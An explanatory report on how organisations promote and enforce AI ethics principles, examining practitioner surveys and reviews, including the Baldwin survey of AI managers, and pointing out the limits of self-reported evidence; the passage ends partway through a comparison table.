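# How organisations enforce AI ethics principles: what practitioners report and what can be verified

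## What it means to enforce AI ethics principles

AI ethics principles are formal statements of how people should build and use artificial intelligence. An organisation may write its own or adopt another body's. The statements are general and tend to name the same few values. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 of the best-known sets from governments, researchers and companies. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17. Company texts can be very brief. Google's ran to 882 words and Microsoft's to 75.

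The Partnership on AI, an association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM, probably issued the first set of AI ethics principles in 2016. Google, IBM and OpenAI published theirs in 2018. Most technology companies began to work actively on responsible AI that same year, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). Responsible AI is the industry's usual name for work meant to put the principles into effect. This work can be done by any practitioner, which here means anyone who works on AI systems in an organisation, including managers, analysts, developers, testers and security staff.

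AI ethics principles are found mainly at large, visible companies, and even most of those disclose none. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital’s Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, checked more than 8,700 AI firms by hand and found 125 sets of principles for the years 2018 to 2022, roughly one for every seventy firms, all with much the same content. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2026), a non-profit that ranks large companies on their social performance, looked at 200 of the world's most influential technology companies and found that 77 (39%) now disclose AI principles, up from 52 (26%) in 2023.

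Companies adopt AI ethics principles for mixed reasons. Ahmed and Jia point to competition for AI scientists, many of whom want their employer to make a public commitment. A one-unit rise in their measure of job postings for AI researchers was associated with 22% higher odds that a firm had principles, but they found no such link for a firm's AI patents. Hagendorff sees company guidelines partly as a way to suggest to legislators that industry can govern itself. On either account, the principles may serve their purpose as soon as they are published, whether or not staff follow them.

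### Principles and business codes

Companies had general codes of conduct for their staff, known as business codes, long before they had AI principles. Researchers have studied business codes for decades, and their work is useful here because both kinds of document set out how staff ought to behave and include transparency, fairness and accountability.

Unlike a business code, which addresses every employee, AI principles address only those who work with AI. A company writes its own business code but can take its AI principles from elsewhere, as several banks in Singapore did with a set from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator. The wording also differs, which probably matters most for enforcement. Business codes mix statements of value with rules that an employee can plainly keep or break, such as a limit on gifts from suppliers, while AI principles rely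 heavily on values. A manager can establish that a buyer accepted an expensive watch much more easily than that a data scientist was insufficiently fair.

Smith School of Business' *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* summarises an interview study that identified eleven components that can affect the adoption of AI principles. Seven of them, including communication, training and measurement, also apply to business codes. The other four are specific to AI: technical processes such as checklists and impact assessments, adequate technical infrastructure, the structure of the organisation, and cooperation between disciplines. Companies should therefore be able to apply much of what they know about codes, but they lack experience of turning values into instructions for people who build models.

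### A fairness principle in a team's week

An organisation promotes AI ethics principles by making staff aware of them and able to follow them. It enforces the principles by monitoring whether staff follow them and acting when they do not.

Suppose a bank adopts the principle that its AI systems should treat customers fairly. It also issues a guideline, a written text that tells staff what a principle requires of their work. Under this guideline, a team rebuilding the bank's loan-scoring model must compare the model's approval rates for men and women before release and explain in writing any gap above five percentage points. The team's manager goes through the guideline at a planning meeting, and two new analysts take a course on bias in credit data. Both activities are promotion. Enforcement happens when a reviewer from the risk department reruns the comparison, finds an unexplained gap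 of 14 points and holds back the release. The held release is a consequence, meaning something that happens to a person or project when someone ignores or breaks the principles. A reprimand or a lost bonus would also count.

The team at this bank has broken a specific rule. Many teams elsewhere have no such rule to break, because their employer has a principle but no guideline under it. If one of those teams builds a scoring model without considering fairness, it has breached no rule, but it has failed to apply the principle in its work, which is non-adoption. A team can also follow a rule without adopting the principle, by running the one comparison the rule requires and ignoring everything else about the model that might be unfair.

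The difference between breaching a principle and not adopting it affects what a manager can penalise. Non-adoption is harder to penalise than a breach, which has a date and usually an identifiable person responsible. It is spread over months of ordinary decisions, so the manager must first show what staff should have done instead. Even so, in the 2024 survey of 414 practitioners reported in *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025), one respondent in a managerial role wrote of "stringent measures on failure to adopt the principles".

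### The steps from principle to conduct

Between the sentence on the bank's website and the decision on a loan lie five steps:

- the text exists;
- the staff whose work it covers know about it;
- they can apply it, which takes skill, time, data and an agreed meaning;
- someone checks whether they have applied it;
- something follows if they have not.

A failure at any step can leave the principle without effect, though a conscientious team may act fairly with nobody checking. If the text exists and 80% of the teams that reach each of the four remaining steps complete it, about 41% of teams complete all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

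Publishing AI ethics principles is easier than enforcing them. The World Benchmarking Alliance describes publication as only the first step, and *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) makes the same argument in its title.

Practitioners can know a principle without being able to apply it. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 empirical studies of responsible AI in industry and found that practitioners' awareness has grown, but many still lack the training, expertise and organisational support to do the work well.

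The loan model shows why awareness of a principle may not be enough. Suppose the team tests the model on 1,000 men, of whom 800 repaid an earlier loan, and 1,000 women, of whom 600 did. The model approves 90% of the people who repaid and 20% of those who did not, for men and women alike. It approves 760 men (720 + 40) and 620 women (540 + 80), which is the 14-point gap that the reviewer found. Under the bank's guideline, the team has to explain that gap. If the guideline instead compared approval rates among people who repaid, the gap would be zero. The word "fairness" does not specify which comparison is right, so an analyst who has read the principle and agrees with it may still not know what to do.

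*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) draws on earlier research to argue that companies' AI ethics principles seldom come with concrete commitments or clear enforcement mechanisms. Hagendorff argues that the usual sanctions in ethics generally, reputational damage and restrictions on membership of a professional body, pose little threat. The Institute of Business Ethics and the firm Acteon interviewed senior leaders about their employees' use of generative AI. According to Cambridge Network's *New research*, some of the leaders recognised that they do not yet have clear ways to verify what their staff do with it.

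Researchers who study organisations use the word "decoupling" for a formal policy that has no real connection to daily work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school principal who introduces a formal scheme to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. The gap may be between policy and practice, as when the bank's guideline requires a comparison and nobody runs it. It may also be between practice and outcome, as when the team runs the comparison before every release and files its explanation, but the model's treatment of applicants does not change.

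Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, who said that policies, practices and outcomes did not match. The researchers consider AI ethics especially prone to a gap between practices and outcomes because its results are hard to measure. An inspector who only checked whether the team had followed procedure would miss that gap.

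### Four grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about any of these steps varies in strength. The weakest is a statement that a practice exists, such as the team's manager telling a researcher that the bank reviews its models for fairness. A document is stronger, such as the guideline itself, the minutes of a review or a list of who took the course. Stronger still is a check in which someone other than the person reporting compliance compares the claim with records, systems or conduct. Compliance that passes this check is verified compliance. A fourth kind of evidence is a test of whether the practice changes behaviour, normally by comparing people who are subject to it with people who are not.

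The manager's account to the researcher is self-report, meaning what people say about themselves or their organisation. It is open to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself or one's employer look good, and questions about whether one's company behaves ethically are especially likely to invite it. Sincere answers can also be wrong. The interviews by the Institute of Business Ethics and Acteon suggest that an organisation can be unaware of the gap between its principles and its practice. Still, self-report may be the only way to learn whether staff understand a principle or dare to raise an objection, and a manager who admits that nobody checks has little reason to make it up.

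Financial auditors have long had rules on how far to trust what a company's staff tell them. Under *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, asking staff is not enough to conclude that a control works. Evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Auditors can inspect records, watch a procedure, or repeat it themselves, as the risk reviewer did with the bank's comparison, though people may behave differently when they know they are being watched. Auditors cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type. Similarly, a survey of several hundred practitioners gives a better picture of what practitioners report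 than a survey of thirty, but it does no more to verify that what they report is true.

Documents also need careful interpretation. The World Benchmarking Alliance's figure of 39% shows only that the texts exist; people inside those companies may not have read them. A signature on a completed fairness review is also weak evidence. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body that represents company auditors, confirming that someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. An auditor would normally want to know what steps the reviewer took, which differences they investigated and how they reached their conclusions.

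Even a thorough outside check may establish only that a practice takes place, not whether it changes what people do. Few researchers have tested its effect on behaviour. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and two ran controlled experiments.

Hagendorff describes a 2018 experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to eleven scenarios requiring ethical decisions, on matters such as collecting user data and being honest with a customer. Some participants had seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Their answers did not differ significantly from the others' in any scenario, among the students or the professionals. Hagendorff concludes that such codes have almost no effect, but the experiment does not support so broad a conclusion. Participants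 answered written questions rather than doing their jobs, and the experiment tested only the effect of seeing a code. It does not show what training, checks or consequences would have added.

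## The survey that asked AI managers how they enforce the principles

In *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer of the University of Maine asked people who manage AI work how they promote and enforce AI ethics principles in their organisations. They ran the survey in August and September 2024 and kept the answers of 414 people in 43 countries. They posted the paper in August 2025. A revised version by Baldwin and colleagues, *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, followed in December and was then under review.

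A sample of 414 people is large for a field that relies mostly on interviews, but only 62 of them were managers eligible for the questions about enforcement. About 33 of those managers appear to have written an answer to the most direct question.

### Who answered

Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies, supplied 276 of the respondents. The other 138 came from forums and social networks, including Reddit, Quora, LinkedIn, Kaggle and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Prolific respondents had to be adults who spoke fluent English, used AI tools at least once a week, knew common programming languages, had worked for more than two years and were in a software-related industry. Prolific does not let researchers select by job role, so Baldwin and colleagues relied on respondents to state their own.

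The researchers paid Prolific members an average of $12.58 an hour and offered forum users a raffle for four $25 gift cards. According to the paper, forum users needed at least two years of experience in AI development or research. But Ghanavati's invitation on Hugging Face's forum, *Study with AI researchers and development team members*, asked only for two years in software development "or a related field". Of all respondents, 10.1% had no experience of developing AI and another 30% had one to two years.

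The researchers avoided mentioning ethics during the consent process so that people who care about the subject would not be more likely to take part. The forum invitation also described the survey as a study of AI development, but it included Wörsdörfer's job title, which contains the words "Computing Ethics".

Baldwin and colleagues then removed people who had finished in under three minutes, copied someone else's answers or written in a language other than English. They also removed 24 people whose answers looked AI-generated, either because they were abnormally long or because one person's answers were all similar in length, vocabulary and structure. The researchers accept that some AI-generated answers may remain and that they may have excluded some genuine professionals. The removals they list do not fully explain the final sample of 276. They recruited 450 people on Prolific, of whom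 120 did not finish, and the listed removals reduce the remaining 330 to no fewer than 309. Some of those recruited may never have started.

Developers were the largest group, with 195 people (47.1%), followed by 76 managers (18.4%) and 54 requirements analysts (13.0%), who set out what a system has to do. The other respondents were 29 testers and maintenance staff, 26 AI researchers, 19 security and privacy experts, 5 ethicists or lawyers, and 10 people in other roles. The managers' group includes chief executives and chief technology officers as well as people who run a single project. "Product manager" appears in both the managers' group and the analysts' group, so two people with the same job could have received different questions.

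Everyone answered the same twelve opening questions. The researchers then separated the 307 people with professional experience of developing AI from the 107 without it, and gave most of the experienced group extra questions specific to their role. Of the 76 managers, 62 had this experience, and the other 14 did not receive the questions on promotion and enforcement.

Almost 40% of respondents worked at organisations with 50 people or fewer. Ahmed and Jia found that few AI firms have published any principles, so many respondents may work for an employer without a formal statement. Baldwin and colleagues built the survey around nine principles that Wörsdörfer had compiled from earlier sets, including privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. A manager could therefore report enforcing "AI ethics principles" at a company that has never adopted any.

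### What the managers selected

Sixty of the managers answered this question. They chose from a list of actions their company might be taking to promote AI ethics, and could select more than one.

| Action | Managers | Share of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Train employees in AI ethics | 36 | 60% |
| Implement ethics guidelines for AI development and deployment | 36 | 60% |
| Engage outside experts on AI ethics | 33 | 55% |
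| Establish an AI ethics committee | 33 | 55% |
| Regularly audit AI systems for ethics compliance | 31 | 51.67% |
| Prefer not to say | 3 | 5% |

Only five more managers chose the most common action than the least common, so the order of the list means little. More importantly, none of the options is a penalty, so a manager whose company withholds bonuses or blocks launches over ethics had no way to report that. The question was about promoting the principles, and regular audits are the only option that is clearly enforcement. Even an audit is only monitoring unless someone acts on what it finds. The table therefore doesn't show whether companies use penalties or how common they are.

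It is also unclear what the managers meant by "audit". Developers, analysts and testers answered a similar question about whether their company assesses the risks and impacts of its products, including ethical ones. Of 107 developers, 64.5% said yes, as did about 53% of analysts and eight of 13 testers. But when describing these assessments, one developer wrote about the security team's regular checks on software and another wrote only "Peer reviews". One tester said the assessment took place in an early phase and "now things are streamlined". All of these respondents could truthfully say yes, although only some were describing a check on ethics.

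Three ethicists with experience of AI development reported that their companies evaluate AI systems for ethical dilemmas at a project milestone or after an incident. None chose the options for continuous evaluation or evaluation before deployment. Baldwin and colleagues point out that three people are too few to generalise from. Still, a review that happens only after an incident comes too late to stop a launch.

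The regional results rest on very small numbers. Among managers outside North America and Europe, 86.7% reported regular audits, and 73.3% reported training, the same share as reported engaging outside experts. These percentages fit 13, 11 and 11 people out of 15. The highest European figure, 63.64% for guidelines, fits seven people out of 11. If 15 is the right number, that group accounts for 13 of the 31 managers in the table who reported audits, and only 18 of the other 45 managers (40%) reported them. The group may also combine people from Africa, Latin America, Asia, Australia and the Middle East, so its high figure for audits does not describe any one country or legal system.

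### Responsibility and effectiveness

The managers also selected who is responsible for making sure people follow the principles, and they could choose more than one party. Of the 61 managers, 39 (63.93%) chose the AI development team, 39 chose upper management, 26 (42.62%) chose the AI ethics committee, and 26 chose the internal legal and compliance team. On average, managers chose just over two parties.

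A manager who names both the development team and upper management as responsible may be describing a sensible division of work, in which developers apply the principles and executives answer for the result. The same answer could equally mean that nobody in particular has to act when a team ignores the principles. The survey does not show which is true. Its results do suggest that some ethics committees have a limited role: 33 managers reported having a committee but only 26 held one responsible, so at least seven did not hold their own committee responsible. Baldwin and colleagues recommend that managers give compliance teams more authority over ethical decisions and set up dedicated ethics councils.

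Most managers said their products integrate the principles effectively. Of the 61 who answered, 17 chose "extremely effective" and 18 "moderately effective", together 57.38%. Another 17 chose "somewhat effective". Five chose "moderately ineffective", three chose "extremely ineffective" and one preferred not to say.

The scale may have raised these figures, because three of its five points were positive and none was neutral. A manager with no strong view would probably have chosen "somewhat effective". The managers were also judging products they were at least partly responsible for, and they had no common standard. One may have been thinking of a measured reduction in bias and another of a product that had drawn no complaints.

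### What the managers wrote

One of two open-ended questions asked the managers for examples of how they ensure that their team follows the principles during development. The paper reports six answers, four of which mentioned developing ethical guidelines. One manager mentioned "developing AI-specific red-teams", which are groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. Of the paper's examples, this comes closest to checking a system.

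The other question asked managers how they promote and enforce the principles within their organisation. Of those who answered, 30.3% mentioned implementing ethical guidelines, 21.21% mentioned communicating guidelines to employees and 21.21% mentioned educating employees about AI ethics. Baldwin and colleagues do not state how many people answered, but the number can be worked out from the percentages. No more than 62 managers received the question, and 33 is the only number of answers up to 62 that can produce 21.21%, which is then seven people. With 33 answers, 30.3% is ten people. This survey's picture of how companies usually enforce AI ethics principles therefore comes from groups of ten, seven and seven people.

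These three categories cover at most 24 answers, so at least nine fall outside them. The paper quotes two managers on the difficulties they face. One said the company builds what its clients require and "cannot control the end usage". The other, at a company with fewer than five workers, said keeping everyone informed "is easy right now". A company that small may not need a committee or a formal audit, because the person in charge can see what everyone is doing.

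Only one of the quoted answers mentions a penalty: "use of stringent measures on failure to adopt the principles". It does not specify what the measures are, who would face them or whether the company has ever used them. They could range from a difficult conversation to dismissal. They also apply to failing to adopt the principles, which is harder to establish than breaking a specific rule.

Baldwin and colleagues placed this answer under communication with employees, next to one about teaching staff that AI is there to aid the system. That makes sense if the manager meant warning staff about strict measures, but an analyst interested in enforcement could reasonably have created a separate category for penalties. Baldwin sorted the answers to this question into themes, and Wörsdörfer reviewed the results. For the questions about each principle's risks, two researchers first sorted 100 responses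 independently and then resolved their disagreements, but the managers' answers did not go through that step. There were only 33 of these answers, so moving one changes a category's share by three percentage points.

### How far 33 answers can be generalised

Suppose, for the moment, that the 33 managers were a random sample of all AI managers. A 95% interval gives a range for the true share among all managers. If researchers drew many samples of this size and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The Wilson method is suitable for small samples. With p as the share in the sample and n as the number of answers, the interval is:

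(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

For the ten managers who mentioned guidelines, p is 10/33 and the interval runs from about 17% to 47%. Communication and education were each mentioned by seven managers, and the interval for each runs from about 11% to 38%. The intervals overlap too much to show whether guidelines are really more common than the other two methods.

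For the one manager who mentioned stringent measures, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 15%. The share of managers who would mention penalties could therefore be anywhere from almost none to roughly one in seven. This calculation assumes that only one of the 33 answers mentioned a penalty, but the paper quotes only a selection, so there may have been more.

The real uncertainty is larger because the sample was not random. The managers had signed up to a paid panel or come across a post online, and they had to be comfortable answering in English. Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific's members may not represent AI development teams in general, and added the forums partly for that reason. The second group of volunteers made the sample more varied, but still not representative.

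If all 62 eligible managers saw the question, 29 of them gave no answer that the researchers counted. The share of all 62 who would have mentioned guidelines could then range from 16%, if none of the 29 would have, to 63%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but people who skipped the question might differ from those who answered, since a manager whose company does nothing to enforce the principles would have little to write.

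### Why penalties may be more common than the answers suggest

People who answer an open question usually write down the first one or two things that come to mind, not everything their company does. This question also asked about promotion and enforcement together, so a manager could write "we train our staff" and consider the question answered. The same manager might work under a disciplinary policy that covers breaches of the AI guidelines, but not mention it because they think of it as a matter for the personnel department.

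Managers reported training and guidelines more often when they could select them from a list. On the closed question, 60% selected each, while on the open question 30.3% mentioned guidelines and 21.21% mentioned education. If penalties followed the same pattern, the one written answer in 33 that mentioned them would correspond to about 6% to 9% of managers selecting a penalty from a list. This is only a rough illustration, because different numbers of managers answered the two questions and the format may affect answers about penalties differently.

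The difference could also arise because the list overstated the common practices, in which case the written answers may be closer to the truth. Selecting an item from a list takes little effort, and some managers may have selected training because it seemed like something their company ought to provide. Researchers could settle the matter by adding penalties to the list and asking anyone who selects them for the most recent example.

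Social desirability bias could raise or lower the reported number of penalties. Some managers may avoid mentioning penalties because they sound harsh, while others may want to appear strict, especially when the question contains the word "enforce". Baldwin and colleagues list this bias among their study's limitations, along with faulty memory and the general weakness of self-report. Anonymity probably reduced the bias somewhat, since one AI researcher admitted in the same survey to lying in ethics statements.

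### Familiarity with the principles and attention to ethics

Respondents who were more familiar with AI ethics principles were more likely to report using them in development. Among respondents with experience of developing AI, 23.92% said they always consider the principles in their work, 44.52% said they often do, and about 12% answered "rarely" or "never".

The survey does not show that teaching staff about the principles would change their conduct, although an employer might take this link as a reason to teach them.

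Attention to ethics may come before knowledge of the principles. For example, a developer whose manager asks for an ethics review may read up on the principles to carry it out. The employer may also cause both. A bank under close supervision might brief its staff on the principles and require them to document the fairness of their models, while a small games company does neither. Comparing the two companies' staff would show a link even if the briefings had no effect. Statistical adjustment for company size or job role can account for some of these differences, but only those the researchers measured.

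Each respondent also reported both measures in the same sitting. Someone who tends to choose high points on a scale, or who wants to look conscientious, will report both more knowledge and more attention, even if they build AI systems no differently from other respondents.

Respondents in roles that were more familiar with the principles were not always more likely to say that they consider them. Managers were the most familiar, and 91.5% of them said that they consider the principles at least occasionally. Testers and security experts tended to be the least familiar with the principles other than privacy, yet 92.3% of testers and 91.7% of security experts said the same. Those percentages fit 12 out of 13 testers and 11 out of 12 security experts, so the results may be due to chance in a small sample. Security experts may also have been thinking mainly of privacy, which is part of their job.

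More specific tests gave mixed results. Baldwin and colleagues ran 16 statistical tests, enough that at least one is likely to show a link by chance, so they also applied a stricter threshold of about 0.0031, the usual 0.05 divided by 16. Managers who knew the principles better tended to rate the principles' integration into products as more effective, with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no link) of 0.0080. For analysts, the link between familiarity and writing ethics into requirements documents had a p-value of 0.0126. Both results pass the usual threshold but fail the stricter one. The paper's summary nevertheless presents greater familiarity as making integration more likely "during both documentation and design", which is more than these two tests support.

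Of the 34 analysts who answered, 19 said they always or often include ethics principles in their requirements documents, and eight said they rarely or never do. An outsider could at least inspect such documents, but nobody compared them with the analysts' answers.

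## What other surveys and interviews report

The August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues covers 161 studies, so it gives a much broader picture than a single survey of managers. It describes growth since about 2023 in awareness, formal policies, dedicated roles and internal audits. More than 120 of the studies also report that companies give AI ethics work low priority.

### The review's method

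Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew. They searched four computer science databases by keyword, made targeted searches in databases for other disciplines, and then followed citations until they found no new relevant papers. They included only peer-reviewed papers based on evidence gathered from people who work on AI in industry, for example through interviews or surveys. This rule would exclude a study that checked a company's records without involving any of its staff, so the review is a poor source of evidence on verified compliance.

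Most of the evidence is what practitioners told researchers. The 106 interview studies averaged 27 participants, or about 2,900 people in total. The 28 surveys averaged 201 respondents, though a few had around 1,000. Another 26 papers used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. Some papers used more than one method. Just nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia.

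Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published papers that met the review's criteria. The reviewers had to judge which themes mattered and how to group the papers, and a team with no ties to the industry might have chosen differently. This does not make their findings wrong, and the finding about low priority is unflattering to technology companies.

### What has grown since about 2023

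In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Teams that tested their models for fairness often did so because one person pushed for it or because the press had reported a problem. From 2023, researchers more often found teams with an established testing procedure and companies with posts such as AI ethics specialist or responsible AI engineer. Some companies had turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits. Others had made good documentation a performance target for employees.

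Deng and colleagues do not count how many papers report each of these changes. They base the trend mainly on a comparison of older and newer studies, which recruited different people in different ways. If newer studies recruit more people with "responsible AI" in their job titles, they will find more companies that have such jobs.

For one study in the review, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, which a change in who took part cannot explain. But this result is based on what practitioners said, and three years of public debate about AI could have changed how they talk about ethics more than how they build systems.

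### Low priority

Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often put other AI development ahead of responsible AI. Practitioners described teams with too few staff and deadlines that left time only for superficial tests. Some met resistance from senior managers when their work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups found it especially hard to prioritise the work.

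This is a count of papers, not of companies or practitioners. A paper may qualify whether one interviewee or all of them raised the problem, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect AI ethics.

The complaint about low priority has continued as policies and roles have increased. The review includes 54 papers from before 2023 and 107 from 2023 onwards. Even if all 54 earlier papers mentioned low priority, at least 67 of the later ones (63%) must have done so too.

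Both findings can be true of the same company. The bank in the loan example could appoint a fairness specialist and adopt a review procedure, yet allow two days to review a model that took six months to build. A researcher who asked about roles and policies would record progress, while one who asked the specialist about a normal week would hear that fairness work gets low priority.

Two other problems are about as common in the review. More than 120 papers report a lack of expertise or training, even among practitioners responsible for the work, and more than 100 find that available guidance and tools are too abstract to apply to real projects.

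For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners about bias, and many described limited enforcement of ethical standards. Nine interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, but the accounts are consistent with the larger body of interviews.

### Three earlier surveys

*The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 249 people in 211 software companies, 106 of which developed AI. Just over half of the companies were Finnish and a quarter were American. The researchers had planned to measure how much more the AI companies knew about AI ethics than the others, but the two groups gave very similar answers. The researchers concluded that AI ethics guidelines had not had a notable effect on practice.

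That conclusion is indirect because it comes from comparing companies that build AI with those that do not, rather than companies that use guidelines with those that do not. Some individual answers are more informative. When asked about legal liability, 39% of respondents skipped the question or answered "I don't know". Respondents at 43% of the companies said they could trace decisions back to individuals, but the written answers from many of these companies made the researchers doubt it.

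Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 AI practitioners and lawmakers (including lawyers) in 20 countries between September 2021 and April 2022. Of these, 77% worked for organisations that consider ethics in their AI processes or develop policies for AI projects. That figure could therefore include organisations with no written policy. Given a list of possible obstacles, 81.8% agreed that a lack of ethical knowledge was a problem and 68.7% that a lack of monitoring bodies was. The researchers used "monitoring bodies" to mean outside regulators, so the 68.7% does not show how many companies check their own work.

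For *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2023), Pant, Hoda and colleagues surveyed 100 AI practitioners, 83 of them through Prolific, between October 2022 and February 2023. Of the 100, 71% had two years of experience or less in the field. The most common reason they gave for knowing about AI ethics was workplace rules and policies.

Workplace rules account for 23.16% of responses in the paper, but this figure understates their importance because respondents could choose several reasons. The published percentages fit a total of 272 choices, 63 of them for workplace rules, so 63 of the 100 practitioners had learned about AI ethics at least partly from their employer's rules. Knowing the rules did not always give people a reason to follow them. One respondent considered ethical principles so hard to check that "there is no real incentive to introduce them into the system".

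More recent studies describe teams adapting fairness checklists to their own projects and building them into routine work, so the conclusion by Vakkuri and colleagues that guidelines had little effect is out of date as a general description. Several newer surveys in the 2026 review still rank the lack of knowledge that Khan and colleagues reported as the main obstacle.

### Policies and operations at 1,000 large organisations

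An executive can truthfully say that a company has a policy without knowing how many teams follow it. Surveys are more useful when they also cover specific operations, such as whether the company compares a model's performance across demographic groups. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of senior executives at 1,000 organisations that covered both policies and operations. Researchers from Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture conducted it in February and March 2024.

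The sample favoured organisations likely to have a formal programme. The researchers excluded those with annual revenue below $500 million and respondents with no view of how their organisation makes decisions about responsible AI. They also excluded any organisation that saw no relevant AI risks and expected no AI regulation within five years.

Reuel and colleagues gave each organisation two scores out of 100. The organisational score covered eight areas, including governance and risk management. In each area the executive chose one of five descriptions, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the researchers took the average. The operational score covered specific measures against the risks the executive had said were relevant. A measure scored 100 if the organisation required it for all relevant AI systems and 0 otherwise.

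The top level on each score started at 87.5 points. About 90 organisations (9%) reached it on the organisational score and eight (0.8%) on the operational score, but none reached it on both. Reuel and colleagues take this as evidence of a gap between planning responsible AI and carrying it out.

The scoring rules probably account for part of that gap. Suppose a company has ten relevant measures, requires six of them for all its systems and is still introducing the other four. Its operational score is 60, the third of five levels. If each unfinished measure counted for 75 points, as the second-highest answer does on the organisational questions, the company would score 90 and reach the top level. Measuring the real gap would require both scores to give the same credit for partial progress.

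The average operational score was about 35, meaning that executives reported, on average, that their organisations fully required about a third of the measures relevant to their own risks. Seven percent of organisations had not fully put any of them in place. These figures are low for large companies whose executives had reason to present them well. But executives may not know everything their technical teams do, such as a data scientist's routine tests for bias.

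The survey also found that 45.5% of organisations had an AI ethics board or equivalent, and 25.2% had a senior executive post dedicated to responsible AI. The questionnaire had no question about penalties. The closest item was an answer option describing a governance model with "incentives for front-line personnel". That option also included roles, reporting and several other features, so choosing it does not show that an organisation rewarded or penalised anyone.

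The 2026 review cites this survey as part of its own evidence, so a reader should not count the two as fully independent.

### The Australian index

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) covers smaller organisations as well. In April and May 2025, the research firm surveyed 418 people with significant influence over AI strategy at organisations that had 20 or more employees and were using or introducing AI. The Australian government's National AI Centre sponsored the work.

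Almost every organisation (94%) had some AI standard or guideline in place. That includes sets written by others, such as Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which 46% used. Only 43% had their own. The shares were lower for practices that require more continuing work:

- 36% had developed or run an internal communications and change management programme;
- 33% had set up an AI risk or governance committee;
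- 31% had mechanisms for ongoing auditing and performance monitoring;
- 25% had clearly designated roles with responsibility for the responsible use of AI;
- 24% required training for people who develop or deploy AI products.

The gap was widest among the 70 organisations with the lowest scores. Of these, 81% had a standard or guideline, but on average they had put in place only four or five of the 45 practices that Fifth Quadrant asked about.

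The same people also answered general and specific questions very differently. About 80% agreed that their organisation has a timely process for people to challenge the use or outcomes of its AI systems, but only 36% said it had developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions. Some organisations may handle complaints promptly without a formal process, but that seems unlikely to explain a 44-percentage-point gap. It is easier to agree with a favourable statement about one's employer than to say that it has completed a particular task.

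Fifth Quadrant also asked respondents to rate their organisation's performance from 0 to 10. On human oversight of AI, 58% gave a rating of 8 or more, while 23% had put specific oversight and control measures in place, a gap of 35 points. The gap would be 21 points if it were based on the answers to another question, in which 37% reported having a way for a person to intervene in AI decisions. For testing and monitoring, the report gives a gap of 33 points, but the percentages beside it differ by about 23 points.

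The average index score was 43 out of 100. This probably overstates what organisations have done, because a planned practice earns half as many points as one already in place. An organisation that planned all 45 practices and had introduced none would score 50, and Fifth Quadrant would place it in its "Implementing" group.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) reports an average score of 44 among 413 executives, one point higher than in the 2025 survey. A fall that small could easily be due to chance. The 2025 survey also included more organisations that were new to AI, which could have hidden progress at those that had used it for longer. Nearly 250 organisations have since assessed themselves with an online version of the index, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, but they chose to take part and may differ from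 the organisations in the earlier samples.

The flat Australian score does not contradict the growth described in the 2026 review. The review draws heavily on interviews in the United States and Europe and goes back to 2019, while the two editions of the index are only a year apart. Companies' disclosures may also have grown faster than their practices. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that the share of large technology companies disclosing AI principles rose clearly between 2023 and 2026.

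### Comparing the figures

The table compares these surveys with the Baldwin survey of managers. "Not asked" means the survey had no question on whether the respondent's organisation uses the practice. "Not reported" means the published results include no figure.

| Study and date | Who answered | What the question was about | Guidelines | Training | Audits | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
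| Vakkuri and colleagues, published 2020 | 249 people in 211 software companies | Views on transparency, responsibility and liability | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Khan and colleagues, 2021–22 | 99 practitioners and lawmakers | Whether the organisation considers ethics or develops policies for AI projects | 77%, including organisations that only consider ethics | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
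| Pant and colleagues, 2022–23 | 100 practitioners | Reasons for knowing about AI ethics | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | Executives at 1,000 large organisations | Policies "in place", level of training, use of third-party audits | Asked, but no share in the main results | Asked, but no share in the main results | Asked, but no share in the main results | Not asked |
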